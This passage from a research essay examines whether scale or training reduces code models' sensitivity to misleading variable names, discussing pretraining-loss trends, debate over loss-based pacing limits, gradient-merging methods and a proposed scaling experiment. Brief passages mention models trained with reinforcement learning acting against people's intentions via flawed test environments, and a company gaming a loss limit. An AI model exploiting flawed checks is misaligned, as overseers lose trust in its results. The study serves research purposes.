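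The other main piece of evidence is pretraining loss, the average cross-entropy per token. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports this loss in nats for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. GPT-3.5's loss is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's to choosing among about 2.1.

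Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards most other techniques as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. The post forecasts further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, and says that many advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the newer rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months.

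The shape of the curve is less certain than its direction. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for a change in how it splits text into tokens. It also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the apparent acceleration comes from how the measurement was made. The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out code.

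Both trends plot progress against date, not size. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, rightly wants the loss plotted against training compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often much less, and that people tend to overestimate the figure. If models improve quickly without a matching increase in computation, better methods or better data must account for part of the gain. The trends are strong evidence that progress has not stalled, but much weaker evidence of how much scale contributes to it.

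### How a constant sensitivity can cost less

Neither time horizons nor pretraining loss measures sensitivity to surface cues. The loss is an average, so rare conflicts between names and behaviour barely affect it, and METR does not rename the variables in its time-horizon tasks. Both measures could therefore keep improving without any change in how much misleading names harm a model's performance.

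The time-horizon formula shows what this would look like. Suppose that, for every model, confusing names make a task as hard as a clean one that takes twice as long. With β set to 1 for simplicity, the table shows the chance of completing a task that takes a person one hour.

| Model's horizon | Clean code | Confusing names | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 5 hours | 83.3% | 71.4% | 11.9 |
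| 27 hours | 96.4% | 93.1% | 3.3 |
| 100 hours | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

Confusing names halve the odds of success in every row, so sensitivity to them stays constant. But for someone who only needs one-hour tasks, the problem would almost disappear as horizons grow. The names also in effect halve the model's horizon. Since horizons double every 3.6 months, the harm is equivalent to using a model about 3.6 months older.

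Someone who gives each new model the longest jobs it can manage would see no improvement, because the success rate on a task as long as the model's horizon falls from 50% to 33% in every row. The harm from an unchanged sensitivity therefore fades if people mostly use better models to repeat the same work more reliably, but stays about the same size if they move on to harder work, as many companies do.

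Success on long tasks also implies a limit on how sensitive a model can be to confusing names. If a task contains 100 places where a confusing name could ruin the result, and the failures are independent, a model that completes the task half the time must have less than a 0.7% chance of making an uncorrected mistake at each one. It could achieve this by ignoring the names or by correcting its mistakes. It could also succeed because the task contains few confusing names, and nobody has counted how many there are in METR's tasks.

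### What pretraining loss leaves out

Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea but objected that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A limit based on loss alone would miss the progress made through reinforcement learning.

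Kaplan compared the losses of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly lower loss, scores only 10 points above GPT-4o. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores rise less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

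The figures contradict Pachocki's view less than they might seem to. Reinforcement learning could be bringing out abilities the model gained in pretraining, which would raise the index without lowering the loss. Raschka takes roughly this view, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. Pachocki also acknowledges that reasoning before answering does not lower the loss.

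The two views differ on what would happen if pretraining stopped improving. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough that later training alone could turn them into superhuman AI researchers. If Pachocki is right about where the models' intelligence comes from, later training should run into diminishing returns well before that point. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable. That favours Larsen and colleagues' view, but it does not show how long such progress could have continued.

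Larsen and colleagues also point out that a model can have a high loss and still be capable. A model trained never to write the letter Z would have an infinite loss on any text containing one, but could still be extremely capable. A company could use subtler versions of this trick to stay under an agreed limit. This is another reason not to treat a model's loss as a measure of how well it understands code.

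On surface cues, the best support for Kaplan's side comes from models that share a base. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share one, so they have the same pretraining loss. But when programs are rewritten, V3, which answers immediately, loses about ten times as large a share of its score as R1, which reasons first. A measure of pretraining could not have predicted this difference, which arose without any increase in model size.

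Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction. Training against reliance on surface cues meets this condition, because a tool can rename the variables in any working program and the original tests still show whether a model's answer is correct. A company could generate as many training tasks with misleading names as it wanted. If companies choose to train against this weakness, it should be easier to reduce than poor judgement.

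Developers would have to build the tasks carefully. Kaplan warns that limits on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In training against misleading names, a flaw could be as simple as a test that a program passes even when it follows those names.

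### Training a model to ignore the wording

Some researchers have tried to train robustness directly. Sadrieh's thesis, which covers ordinary language tasks, not code, starts from the view that scale and standard instruction training "raise mean performance but leave prompt sensitivity largely intact". Qin and colleagues, using a different measure, found the opposite for scale. The obvious remedy for prompt sensitivity is to train on several wordings of each task, and Sadrieh examined what happens inside the model during such training.

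For each wording, training computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of the change to make to each parameter. The usual method averages these gradients. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the gradients from at least two of the five wordings had opposite signs on 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the gradients' size by about a fifth. If the signs were random, the gradients would disagree on 94% of the parameters, so they mostly agreed.

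Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves the disagreements by a kind of vote. Suppose that five wordings push one parameter by +0.6, +0.5, +0.1, −0.4 and −0.3 (invented numbers). The method works in three steps:

1. It sets the smallest 20% of the entries in each wording's gradient to zero. Here that removes the +0.1.
2. It adds up what remains and keeps the sign of the total. The sum is +0.4, so the parameter should go up.
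3. It averages only the pushes with that sign. The result is +0.55, whereas the ordinary average of all five would have been +0.10.

A variant called Prompt-DARE removes entries at random in the first step and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets, each with several human-written wordings, and tested them on 11 datasets from kinds of task that the models had not seen in this training. The main measure was how much a model's score on one question varied between wordings, counting only questions that the model could answer under at least one wording. The two merging methods nearly halved this variance in the models where training adjusted every parameter, with little loss of accuracy. If answers are either right or wrong, a model that succeeds with 8 wordings out of 10 has a variance of 0.16 on that question, and one that succeeds with 9 has a variance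 of 0.09. The variance would fall by the same amount if a model went from 2 successes out of 10 to 1, so it matters that accuracy fell only slightly.

The simpler remedies improved consistency less. Mixing several wordings into the training data raised accuracy the most but did not reliably reduce the variance. Sadrieh also tested a method that penalises a model for giving different answers to different wordings, and one that pushes the model's internal representations of those wordings closer together. Both made models somewhat more consistent on the training tasks but not on new ones. A model can apparently learn to ignore wording in its training tasks without learning to ignore it in general, which is another form of the generalisation gap.

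The experiment provides little evidence about scale, because the training method changed along with model size. Sadrieh adjusted every parameter of the two small models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, but used LoRA for the two 8-billion-parameter models. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest unchanged. If the larger models gained less, either their size or LoRA could be the reason. Merging also multiplies the memory needed for gradients, because it requires a separate one for every wording.

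ObscuraCoder (2025) did similar work for code, adding about 55 million pairs of ordinary and obfuscated programs to the pretraining data of models with 255 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models did better on tests of code understanding and completion than models with ordinary pretraining, so at this size learning from obfuscated code seems to help general ability. Shen and colleagues instead retrained existing models on code with placeholder names, which roughly halved the harm from misleading names but slightly lowered performance on normal code. The difference may come from the stage of training, since a model that sees obfuscated programs from the start has no existing reliance on names to unlearn, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

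These interventions support the view that training can reduce sensitivity without making models larger. They do not support the stronger view that varied data is enough by itself. Training on more wordings of the same tasks, the most straightforward use of varied data, made Sadrieh's models more accurate but not more consistent.

### An experiment that isolates size

Hardly anyone has tested whether scale alone removes the reliance on surface cues, because successive flagship models differ in many ways at once, and even within one family, companies usually train larger models on more data. Miceli-Barone and colleagues treated model size and amount of training data as one quantity because each family's developers had balanced them by a fixed rule, meant to get the best predictions from a given amount of computation.

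"Scale" can mean more parameters with the same data, or more parameters and more data in the usual proportion. More data contains more programs that break conventions, so a model could improve because it saw more exceptions rather than because it had more parameters to learn from them. To tell which caused the improvement, an experiment has to vary parameters and data separately.

One design would be to train models of five sizes from scratch, with 0.1, 0.4, 1.6, 6.4 and 25.6 billion parameters. All would have the same architecture and be trained on the same text in the same order, once with 125 billion tokens and once with 500 billion. Each combination of size and token count would have three versions, with misleading but consistent names in 0%, 1% or 10% of the training code. Training each version from three random starting points would give 90 models.

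The test would use programs that people wrote after the researchers had collected the training data, so that larger models could not benefit from a better memory. Every model would see each program with its original names, with placeholders and with misleading names. Researchers would record how strongly it prefers the correct output to the one that the name suggests, as well as whether it answers correctly, because small models that get everything wrong can still differ in how wrong they are. They could then fit

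$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\ln N + c\ln D + r\,(-k + s\ln N + u\ln D)$$

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of data, with *N* and *D* each measured relative to a middle value. The switch *r* is 1 for misleading names and 0 for the originals. The coefficients *b* and *c* describe how ability grows, *k* is the harm that misleading names do to a model at those middle values, and *s* and *u* show whether more parameters and more data, respectively, reduce that harm.

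If *s* is clearly positive, increasing model size is enough to reduce reliance on names. If *s* is close to zero while *b* is positive, larger models are more capable but just as sensitive to names, as in the table of time horizons. If *s* is negative, misleading names do more harm to larger models. If it is negative enough to outweigh *b*, accuracy on code with misleading names falls as models grow, which is inverse scaling. Fitting *k* separately for the three versions of the training data would show how much the misleading examples help, and whether 1% of them helps as much as making the model a hundred times larger.

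With 10,000 questions instead of the 800 in CRUXEval, the standard error of each model's loss would fall from about 1.7 points to about 0.5, small enough to detect a 4-point difference between two models. The three random starts matter too, because two models trained the same way can still behave differently.

Training all 90 models would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, by the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token. This is roughly 1% of the 10²⁶ that McCandlish gave as an upper figure for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. A leading company could easily run this much training, but most university groups could not.

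A second stage could give all the models the same reinforcement learning, except that half would train on code with accurate names and half on code with misleading ones. It is harder to compare model sizes fairly at this stage, because a small model may never earn a reward on tasks that suit a large one. But if the researchers choose easier tasks for the small models, training differs with size again. They could report results both with the same tasks for every model and with easier tasks for the small ones.

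The largest model in this design would still be much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and a trend across five sizes may not hold for larger models. If AI companies already train series of smaller models to forecast how a large one will turn out, they would only need to run the renaming test on those models to extend the comparison.
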